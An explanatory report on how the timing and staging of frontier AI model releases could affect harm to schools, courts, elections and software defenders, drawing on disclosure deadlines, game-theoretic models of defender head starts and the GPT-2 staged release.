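# Timing AI Releases to the Speed at Which Schools, Courts, Elections and Software Defenders Can Adapt

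## What release timing means and how it could change harm

Release timing is the choice of when, and in what steps, the developer of an AI model lets people outside the company use it. It comes up mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. People who run schools, courts, elections and software systems have usually planned around weaker models, and they need time to change their practice when a stronger one appears. Some also work towards dates they cannot move. If harm depends on when a release comes relative to those dates and delays, a developer could reduce it by changing the release date, without changing the model.

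Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November 2026, six days after the US midterm elections. If it had opened Fable 5.2 to the public on 27 October instead, with the same abilities, price and safeguards, anyone who wanted to use it to write thousands of tailored messages with the wrong polling times would have had a week in which those messages could stop people from voting. Election officials would have had that same week to notice and respond. By 9 November the midterm vote was over, and officials had two years before the next federal election. Timing matters in a similar way for a university that collects take-home exams on a Friday. If a stronger model comes out the Monday before, students can use it to answer questions that staff tried out only on its predecessor, whereas a release the Monday after is too late to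 affect those exams and leaves staff a term to rewrite the next set.

Polling day and the exam deadline are critical dates, meaning fixed dates after which harm is hard to correct. An institution's adaptation time runs from when it notices a new capability to when it has changed its practice. The example shows only how timing could matter, and is not evidence that Fable 5.2 would have caused anyone to lose a vote.

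### What counts as a release

Developers can open a system partway. Looking back over generative systems from 2018 to 2022, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access:

- **Fully closed:** only the developer, or one team inside it, can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer opens the system in steps over a period.
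- **Hosted:** people use the model through an app or website that runs on the developer's servers.
- **Cloud or API:** other companies' software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface, and the model itself stays on servers under the developer's control.
- **Downloadable:** people can copy the model's trained parameters, or weights, to their own machines.
- **Fully open:** the developer also publishes the training data, code and documentation.

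Staged release is more a way of moving through the other levels on this list than a level of its own. A developer can stage a release by model size (as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019), features, user groups or regions. The gaps between stages give the developer and outside researchers time to watch for misuse and study likely harms. Solaiman found no standard length for these gaps and thought that substantial research on social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

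Fable 5.2 shows what a release looks like in late 2026. Paying subscribers use it in Anthropic's app, and developers reach it through Anthropic's programming interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. When a safeguard flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model often answers it. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without those safeguards (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026), and organisations have to apply for it. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

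A model can have several release dates, depending on who is getting access. The most useful one to pin down is general release, when any member of the public or any paying customer can use the model. An affected institution that gets access, or even just notice, before then has a head start, as software defenders did in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

The form of a release also determines whether a developer can reverse it if the timing proves wrong. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release on 9 June 2026, later had to suspend access, and then restored it; Gangwar attributes the suspension to government directives. A company that hosts its model can suspend access in this way, or impose a feature freeze, switching off one function for a limited period such as exam hours. Neither is possible with an open-weight model, because users keep the copies they have downloaded. A developer can also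 lose this control through a leak, even when it has planned a staged release. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Adaptation, and where time enters

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation narrowly, as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability, where diffusion means how widely people can get hold of the capability. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the capability, and restricting access changes the diffusion. A school that moves its essays into a supervised room is adapting, because it reduces harm without changing either. The paper compares this distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building for a warmer climate.

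Bernardi and colleagues trace harm along a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, the use succeeds (the "initial harm"), and wider consequences follow (the "impact"). Adaptation can break the chain at three points. In one of their examples, the harmful use is making synthetic media to mislead voters. Governments can help *avoid* that use by making election interference a crime, and platforms can help by requiring proof that an account belongs to a human. If the fakes circulate anyway, public awareness campaigns, labels showing where a video came from and detection tools can help *defend* voters against believing them. If voters do believe them, a *remedy* could be an impartial investigation or, in extreme cases and on robust evidence, a new election. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how likely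 the threat is or how well the measures work.

A critical date matters because it rules out the earlier steps in this chain. Until polling day, officials can still work on avoidance and defence, which are mostly cheap and routine. Afterwards only remedy is left, and rerunning an election is expensive and unusual. Harms without a deadline have no such cutoff. A company that discovers a phishing campaign late loses more than one that discovers it early, but the loss doesn't jump on a particular date.

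In this scheme, staged release acts on diffusion and is not itself a form of adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt, so the extra months reduce harm only if people use them to do so. Adapting involves a cycle of three steps, in which people identify and assess a risk, find and compare possible responses, then put one in place and measure whether it works. Adaptation time is roughly the time one cycle takes.

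Early information shortens the first step. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for instance, paid for work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. Early information helps much less with the last step, where the obstacles are money, staff, authority and agreement. A head start would not have helped much with smoking, for example. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act after its dangers were widely understood.

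### Why a delay buys time and not permanent safety

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time available to adapt the "adaptation buffer". It runs from when a capability is foreseen, or first seen at the frontier, until it is widely available. Toner was arguing against proposals to keep dangerous AI out of circulation indefinitely, and the argument depends on separating two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns the best models of the moment, which are fairly easy to find because they need enormous computing clusters. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one fixed level of skill, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid, which becomes cheaper to reach over time.

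Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out why it drops. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing for training. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *h*(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, so that

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

As chips get cheaper for the same work and algorithms get more efficient, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more organisations can afford that level each year. In their example, an image classifier with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same investment also buys better performance over time. This performance effect is why the biggest spenders tend to reach each new capability first. Together, the two effects create a buffer between the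 time a few organisations have a capability and the time many do.

The cost of *using* a capability also falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year. Running the newest models became more expensive over the same period, so falling prices don't indicate that frontier models have stopped advancing.

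Toner wrote that openly available equivalents appear after a lag of months or years. More recent measurements are at the short end of that range. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers and governments can keep new capabilities private for longer, which delays the buffer's end, or researchers can start it earlier by forecasting a capability clearly before anyone has built it. Only the first is a decision about release dates. One developer's waiting does not stop costs from falling, so it can extend the buffer only until someone else offers the same capability.

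Toner had hacking and biological weapons in mind, so applying the idea to schools and elections takes some care. Safeguards on a hosted model can extend the buffer past general release if they block dangerous requests. They do little for an exam board, because writing a competent essay is an ordinary use that no developer would want to block. For essays, the buffer ends on the day of general release, or earlier if a rival's model can already write competent ones.

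Toner also acknowledges that the strategy could fail. Progress may be so fast that several threats arrive together, or operators of critical infrastructure may prove very hard to reform. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would eliminate the buffer without any new release.

### Three ways timing could matter

People who say a model came out "too soon" can mean different things, and what evidence would support the claim depends on which they mean.

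One meaning is **distance from a critical date**, such as an exam or election. If this distance is what matters, delaying a release until a few days after the date should reduce harm even if nobody adapts in the meantime, because the misuse would come too late. The effect should be large for exams and elections but close to zero for data theft, which is about as profitable in any week. It should also vary by country, since countries hold exams and elections on different dates.

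**Length of the head start** works differently, because its effect depends on how long an institution needs to prepare, not on the calendar date. More time should help until the institution has had long enough to adapt, and add little after that. Two weeks of early access may be enough for a software team with a known flaw to patch, but not for an exam board that needs a year to change a syllabus. Head starts are also easier to give to some institutions than to others. A developer can vet a list of security companies, but giving every secondary school early access would nearly amount to releasing the model.

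The remaining possibility is **the interval between releases compared with adaptation time**. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the comparison in symbols. Write τ(AI) for the typical interval between consequential capability changes reaching users, and τ(response) for the time needed to assess a change and respond adequately. A mismatch is possible when

τ(AI) < τ(response).

An institution in this position is still responding to one model when the next arrives. According to the same analysis, the inequality alone implies little, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and the gap between capability and control is not necessarily widening.

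Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 around 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of about twelve and ten weeks. At that rate, a university that revises its assessments once a year would see four or five releases from one developer between revisions. This somewhat overstates the problem, because τ(AI) includes only changes that matter to the institution, and a model that is better at robotics may make no difference to a history essay.

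The mismatch looks worst in lawmaking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Its example is rules that decide which models need stricter risk management by how much computing went into training them. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by using more computing while a model is answering, which a threshold based on training does not measure. Five months later, a UN panel came to a similar view of policymakers' difficulties, according to *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026).

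Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may lock in measures that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed. They do not conclude that governments should simply act sooner. They also compare the pace of law with the pace of AI capability, but a new capability does not reach people as soon as it exists. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below a tenth.

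How much a delayed release helps an institution depends largely on how long the institution needs to adapt. If a law takes three years to pass, holding back a model for six weeks does almost nothing for the legislature. A delay of that length could help institutions that adapt in weeks or months, such as software maintainers, individual schools, or a court that can issue a practice note without waiting for a statute.

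The three can also conflict. A developer that holds a September model until after a November election moves the release away from the critical date, but if its next model is due in December, it will release two models within a month.

### The comparison a test needs

The effect of release timing is the difference in harm between releasing a model on one date and releasing the same model on another, all else equal. If *H*(*m*, *t*) is the harm that follows when a developer releases model *m* at time *t*, the effect is *H*(*m*, *t*₁) − *H*(*m*, *t*₂). Only one of these releases happens, so researchers have to estimate the harm that would have followed the other.

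Most of the obvious ways to estimate how release timing affects harm compare cases that differ in more than the release date. Comparing the school year before a release with the year after measures the effect of having the model, not the effect of releasing it in July instead of May. Comparing an early release with a later one usually means comparing a weaker model with a stronger one, and by the later release the public has had more practice using AI.

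Developers also tend to use a delay to improve the product. When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, and it released Fable 5 with new ones. If Fable 5 then did less harm than an earlier release would have done, the safeguards would be part of the reason, and the extra time outsiders had to prepare might be another. It would be impossible to tell from the outcome alone how much each contributed.

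The estimated effect of a delay also depends on the period over which researchers count the harm. Suppose a model comes out in July instead of May, and an exam board sees less cheating in June. The delay has prevented that harm only if cheating the following June is no worse than it would have been after a May release, which depends on what teachers do during that year.

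## Formal models of when a head start reduces harm

### The 90-day rule for software flaws

Software security has used head starts for longer than AI has. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor (the company that makes the program) privately and sets a date, typically 90 days later, for publishing the details. Until then, the vendor can write a repair, or patch, while most attackers don't know where to look.

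Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors a 90-day deadline because its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, with poor results. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, counting short extensions. There was no control group, though, and some vendors put Project Zero's reports ahead of reports that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws.

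Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, explained why a deadline could help. In their model, a public body sets how long a vendor has before a flaw is disclosed, and the vendor chooses when to release its patch. If disclosure is immediate, attackers learn of every flaw before users can do anything about it. If the vendor has unlimited time, it has little reason to hurry, since much of the damage from an attack falls on its customers. The best deadline is somewhere in between, because extra time lets the vendor do more work but also weakens its reason to start.

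The best length depends on attackers too. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users only if attackers don't find it in the meantime. Once the patch is out, users also need to install it before attackers can use it to work out what the flaw was. AI has made both conditions harder to meet. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, because attackers now find flaws sooner and can turn a patch into an attack almost at once. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Its main reason was that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

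An older model also suggested that stronger attackers can justify shorter secrecy, although this seems counterintuitive. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) found that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers need few resources to search for unknown flaws. Those attackers will attack anyway, so publishing helps them less.

Project Zero chose to shorten its deadline in steps rather than go straight to 30 days. Vendors had warned that an immediate cut would expose users while the vendors were still improving their repair processes. They also warned that a vendor facing a deadline it couldn't meet might stop trying.

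### A race between the patch and the attack

If flaws no longer stay secret for long, defenders could still get another kind of head start by using a new AI model before attackers can. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game between an AI lab, defenders and attackers. The lab moves first and commits to a window of *W* rounds. Defenders get the new model immediately, and attackers get it at general release, *W* rounds later. If *W* is zero, everyone gets it at once. The lab can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole game, leaving them with the previous one.

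The defender and attacker then race over the same flaws. In each one-week round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, build a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack. Shipping always works, but every other attempt succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the step and on which AI model that side has. A side that fails can try again the next week.

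Machines stay vulnerable after a patch ships because users take time to install it. Landolt and colleagues start from an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw, so in their game about a ninth of all machines become safe each week after the patch ships. During this period, an attacker who hasn't yet built an attack can also build one by working backwards from the patch. Each week that the attacker uses a working attack, the damage is proportional to the share of machines still unpatched.

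A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the average time for a whole sequence is the sum of these waits. Take Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders before any wider release. Its estimated rates are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.31 for building a patch, 0.37 for testing it and 0.26 for building an attack. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the defender ships after about

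1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks,

and the attacker is ready after about

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks.

For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding rates are 0.22, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.14. The same sums give three cases:

| Who has which model | Defender ships | Attacker is ready | Who is first on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
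| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model makes both faster and doubles the attacker's lead. Giving it to the defender alone reverses the order.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender having more steps to complete, but their rates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When both sides use OpenAI's older GPT-4o, the steps add up to about 35 weeks for the defender and 39 for the attacker. With o4-mini, a later OpenAI model, the totals are 21 and 23. The defender has more steps in these cases too, but finishes first because it completes them faster on average. With Claude Opus 4.5, the attacker finishes first. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview then helped attackers most,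 since the rate for building an attack nearly doubled while the rates for building and testing patches rose by less than a third. So whether simultaneous access favours attackers depends on which tasks a particular model is better at, and a lab could try to measure that before it picks a release date.

With Opus 4.6, the attacker's time has a standard deviation of nearly eight weeks, so the attacker would still often be first despite the defender's average lead of 1.5 weeks. The head start helps mainly by delaying the attacker's readiness by an average of 4.6 weeks, which leaves less time to do damage.

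The full game covers 48 weeks and up to three flaws. Landolt and colleagues solve it backward from the last week, so that each side makes its best move given what will follow. When both sides have the same model, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's total score barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on unpatched machines. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race because both sides get faster but the defender ends up little better off.

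The lab chooses its window by weighing the defender's score, *u*(*W*), against a cost *c* for each week of waiting:

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *cW*.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws and *c* set at 0.05, the best window is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate general release, this window improves the defender's score by 3.48 and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Subtracting the waiting penalty of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 leaves the lab with a net gain of 2.28.

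To test how much this result depends on the estimated rates, Landolt and colleagues redrew the rates at random 150 times for each of four successive model upgrades, this time modeling a single software flaw. Giving defenders some early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade. For Mythos Preview, it was best in 95% of the draws, with a median window of 12 weeks.

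These percentages are less reassuring than they seem because the rates behind them are estimates. Landolt and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 five sets of instructions to simulate a panel of five experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The panel estimated how often a defender with Mythos Preview builds a working patch in a week, using benchmark results and the developers' own documents. Nobody measured that rate directly. The random draws reflect how much the five simulated experts disagreed. If GPT-5.1 overrates patch-building in general, all five estimates are probably too high, and the draws won't reflect that error.

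The delay cost is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues had no public data for it, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. The 24-week window therefore depends on a number nobody knows. Early access for defenders remained worthwhile across the range they tried, so the case for some window is stronger than the case for any particular length.

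The number of flaws also has a large effect. Each side can attempt only one step a week, so shipping two patches takes the defender about 20 weeks on average, and the best window doubles from 12 weeks to 24. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with early access to Mythos Preview, which would have taken more than fifty years at the game's pace. Real defenders and attackers work on many flaws in parallel, so the game gives no estimate of how long a window they would need.

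### When attackers can find a substitute

In *The Oracle's Gambit* there is only one lab, and the attacker stays on the old model until the window closes. A real attacker might steal the new model, buy access through a middleman or use a rival's product. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this into a condition for a useful head start. Let *T*(P) be the time the chosen defenders take to get their protection working, *T*(S) the time a determined attacker takes to find an adequate substitute for the model, and τ the length of the window. The head start works only if

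*T*(P) < min{*T*(S), τ}.

Commey assumes that each of these events is equally likely to happen in any week, given that it hasn't happened yet. If defenders finish at rate μ per year and attackers find substitutes at rate λ per year, the chance that the head start works is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that one side or the other has finished before it does. Some examples show which of the inputs matters most:

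| Defenders need, on average | Attackers find a substitute in, on average | Window | Chance that the head start works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 24 weeks | 58% |
| 5 months | 4 months | 24 weeks | 42% |
| 5 months | 4 months | No end | 45% |
| 1 month | 4 months | 24 weeks | 80% |

The first row is Commey's own example of a window that is nearly empty despite lasting a year. The second combines Commey's baseline rates with the 24-week window from Landolt and colleagues. The third sets the attacker's time at four months, Epoch AI's estimate of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Extending the window from 24 weeks to forever would add three percentage points to the chance, while getting defenders to finish in one month instead of five would nearly double it.

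The formula leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the chosen defenders, both of which would lower the chance that a head start succeeds. But it can also understate the benefit of a head start, because it counts one as a failure if the attacker finishes a day before the defender, although a late defence can still prevent most of the damage.

Substitutes also affect who a delay hurts. A well-funded attacker may have several other ways to get a similar model, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program has none, so holding the model back leaves the volunteer without the capability for longer. In Commey's model, restricting access gives determined attackers an advantage over ordinary defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. Casual attackers, by contrast, mostly use whatever is easy to get, so they gain nearly all of the new capability from a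 general release and almost none of it during a delay.

Commey compares four policies: keeping a model behind controlled access, giving selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights, releasing the weights immediately with safeguards, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumed values, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% and the head start in 31.3%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, and widening the ranges changed them a lot, so they aren't probabilities. The comparison is more useful for showing which conditions favor a policy. A head start does best where casual misuse is fairly high but many defenders would also benefit from access. Controlled access does best where misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find a substitute.

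### Liability and the use of the window

In Landolt's model, the defender always works as hard as the rules allow, but a real company may do very little with six months of early access. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models the defender's effort as a choice. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. An early-access window gives the bank time to search before attacks begin. The bank's liability, the share of the harm from a breach that it has to pay for, determines how hard it searches during that time.

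Gans finds that it can be better for the bank to pay for only part of the harm, even when there is a window, because the prospect of repair makes attackers hurry. A flaw that the bank will probably repair next month is worth less to an attacker who waits. Suppose that higher liability leads the bank to spend another $3 million on searching. If attackers didn't react, this would cut expected losses by $5 million. If they hurry and the cut is only $2 million, society is $1 million worse off.

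The attacker can't respond in this way during the window. A longer window lets the bank do more of its extra work while the attacker is still shut out, so it calls for liability at least as high as a shorter window does. In the main case Gans studies, where the software has few flaws to begin with, a long enough window makes full liability the best choice. But if many other people are waiting for the model, a window that long may not be worth the delay, and a shorter one with partial liability can be better.

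When a government can set both the window and the liability, the best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately, depending largely on how much people gain from broad access. The more they gain, the more they lose with each week of waiting, which favours a shorter window or, at the extreme, immediate release. If broad access is worth little and the expected harm is large, there is a case for withholding the model. Staged release suits the cases in between, provided that defenders have a reason to use the time.

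Gans also finds that when AI makes searching more productive for both sides, staged release is best in a wider range of cases. The windows don't necessarily need to be longer, though, because defenders finish sooner as well. Landolt and colleagues' results fit this. Their median window for a single flaw is 25 weeks for the step from GPT-4o to o4-mini, but 12 weeks for the step to Mythos Preview.

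### Waiting to learn and waiting for people to adjust

A developer might also delay a release because nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm an activity causes to others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such a tax is not enough for AI, because developers and regulators have different beliefs about the risks and a regulator can't observe what a developer expects. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it.

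The value of waiting depends on what the trial can reveal. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of bringing $20 million in benefits and a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm. Releasing it now is worth $8 million on average. If a trial shows which case is true, but the delay reduces the benefits by $2 million, the average rises to $16.2 million because the developer can drop a harmful model. If the harm appears only once millions of people use the model, the trial reveals nothing and the developer releases it after the delay. The average is then $6.2 million, less than if the developer had released it immediately.

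Economists who agree that learning matters reach different conclusions about speed because they make different assumptions about how learning happens. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risks over time, and find that adoption should be gradual at first and speed up later. In an earlier paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about harms mostly by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption, particularly if adoption can be reversed. On this argument, a hosted model is a better candidate for early release than an open-weight one, which the developer can't take back.

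Going slowly can be justified even when nothing remains to be learned. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) studies workers who lose their jobs to automation, take a long time to move into new ones and can't easily borrow in the meantime. Firms have no reason to take that hardship into account, so they automate faster than is best for society. A government that can't fully compensate the workers does better by slowing automation. The workers' adjustment takes years, so the argument applies more to taxes on automation than to release dates.

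Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, uses a simpler model of institutional delay. Kim draws one S-shaped curve for the spread of AI and another for the coverage of new rules, and treats the area between them as a burden on society. Using dates from the EU's AI Act, Kim finds that starting the law a year earlier would cut the burden by 64.2%, while halving its two-year rollout would cut it by 30.3%. These results are mostly arithmetic, because the area is roughly the distance between the curves' midpoints, initially 1.67 years. Starting earlier shortens that distance by a year, and halving the rollout shortens it by half a year. Likewise, delaying the technology by a year would help as much as starting the law a year earlier, but only if lawmakers start before the release. Kim counts the legal delay from the launch of ChatGPT. If a launch prompts lawmakers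 to act, a later launch would shift both curves and leave the gap unchanged.

### Schools, courts and elections

Applying these results outside software takes some care, because nobody in a school or a court is racing to find one hidden flaw that a single patch would close. The biggest difference is that misuse often takes no preparation. A student can hand in an essay written by a new model on the day it comes out. The attacker's 7.1 weeks then fall to almost zero, and the school can avoid the harm entirely only if it finishes adapting before general release.

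Commey's condition still applies, with *T*(S) as the time until students can get an equally good essay from another company's model. If an exam board needs a year on average to change an assessment, and a rival catches up after four months on average, a 24-week head start has about a 21% chance of working. A longer one could not raise that chance above 25%. Even these estimates are probably too high, because the formula allows for some chance that the board finishes in the first two weeks, whereas a board that revises its syllabus every September cannot finish before September.

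Giving both sides a better model on the same day doesn't always favour the side that causes the harm. Equal access favoured attackers in the case of Mythos Preview because building and testing a patch takes longer than building an attack. But a court clerk can check whether a cited case exists in much less time than a lawyer takes to write the brief, so the court may gain more from equal access than a careless lawyer does. Someone would have to compare the two tasks before concluding that courts need early access.

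The arguments about incentives carry over more directly. A vendor with unlimited time puts off its patch, and a bank that pays little for a breach does little searching. A school may also have weak reasons to prepare, because undetected cheating raises its marks, so giving it three more months could change very little. A release date announced well in advance might do more than a longer, unannounced delay, as long as the school can realistically be ready by then. Vendors warned Project Zero about impossible deadlines, and that warning probably applies to schools too.

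Elections do have determined opponents. A government that runs an influence campaign in another country probably has access to other models, so it will lose little if one developer waits. People who would spread false polling times on a whim are more likely to use whatever is publicly available, so a delay should hinder them more. The hurry that Gans describes may matter less in elections, because anyone trying to stop people from voting already has polling day as a deadline, and better preparation by officials doesn't bring it closer.

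None of these models includes a critical date. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a successful attack on the same number of unpatched machines does the same damage in week 3 as in week 40. Adding a date would be fairly easy. Let *m*(*t*) be the amount of misuse that gets past an institution's defences in week *t*, and *w*(*t*) the harm that each act of misuse does in that week. Total harm is then

*H* = Σ *w*(*t*) × *m*(*t*).

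For false information about polling times, *w*(*t*) drops almost to zero the day after the vote, while for a flaw in a web browser it hardly changes from week to week. Waiting until after an election lowers *H* through *w*(*t*), and a head start lowers it through *m*(*t*).

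## What past staged releases did with the time they gained

A head start reduces harm only if somebody uses it to prepare. Developers have been holding models back since at least 2019, and accounts of those releases give some idea of what they were waiting for and who did anything useful in the meantime. Most of the accounts come from the developers, and none of the releases had a comparison group, so the accounts are better evidence of how people spent the time than of how much harm it prevented.

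### GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had built versions with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), but at first it released only the smallest. It released the 355M version in May, the 774M in August and the 1.5B in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explained that the larger versions tended to write coherent text more reliably. OpenAI worried that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

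The time between releases of different model sizes let OpenAI study how people used one model before deciding about the next. Solaiman and colleagues also hoped that outside researchers would use the time to work on countermeasures, and that the public would learn to be more sceptical of written text. Developers who delayed later models rarely said they did so to give the public time to adapt.

Four research groups worked with OpenAI during the delay. Each signed a non-commercial agreement to use the model, drew samples from it through a secure interface, or did both. The agreements took a long time to negotiate, which suggests that giving thousands of schools a head start would be hard. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after the model had further training on a specialised subject. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the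 Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use the model.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different models on a ten-point scale. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. Most of the gain came with the 774M model, which OpenAI released in August. The 1.5B model, which OpenAI held back for another three months, scored only 0.19 points higher. But these ratings measure how believable a text looks. A spammer may care more about how often the model writes something unusable, and a larger model could still reduce that.

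The work on detection comes closest to a head start. In May OpenAI published texts written by all four models, including the two it had not yet released, so anyone could build a detector for the 1.5B model's writing six months before the model was available. A simple detector based on counts of words and word pairs was right about 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest; guessing would be right 50% of the time. By November OpenAI had a better detector, built on another language model, that caught about 95% of the 1.5B model's text.

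OpenAI did not think the detector was accurate enough to use alone. For example, suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 95 machine-written essays and 495 human ones, so about five out of six accusations would be false. The nine months produced a better tool, but schools and newspapers would still have had to work out how to use it safely.

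It is also unclear how much of this research needed the delay. If OpenAI had released everything in February, many more people could have studied the largest model directly, and someone might have built the better detector sooner. But attackers would also have had the model sooner, and the delay gave researchers a chance to do some of the defensive work before that happened.

Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University did publish a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done, so anyone could download a substitute more than two months before OpenAI released its largest version. Given that substitute and Cornell's scores, the last stage of the delay is the hardest to justify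 as a way of keeping something out of circulation. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate the results whatever OpenAI decided, since the company had already described the model and released a smaller one.

GPT-2's staged release may have mattered more to other developers than to the public. The researchers who built the text generator GROVER also released it in steps, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its internal models private. Solaiman later found that developers restricted access to language models, particularly large ones, more often after GPT-2 than before it. Safety was probably part of the reason, but large companies also wanted to sell models.

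### Why little misuse doesn't show that the delay worked

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, a few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. Those involved mostly seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage in February, and it had declined by the May release. If OpenAI is right, publicity about a model that its developer considers risky can attract people who want to misuse it.

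This "minimal evidence of misuse" was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for releasing the two largest models. That seems sensible, since abuse of the 355M version would have been a good reason to stop there. But the evidence doesn't by itself show whether the wait prevented any harm.

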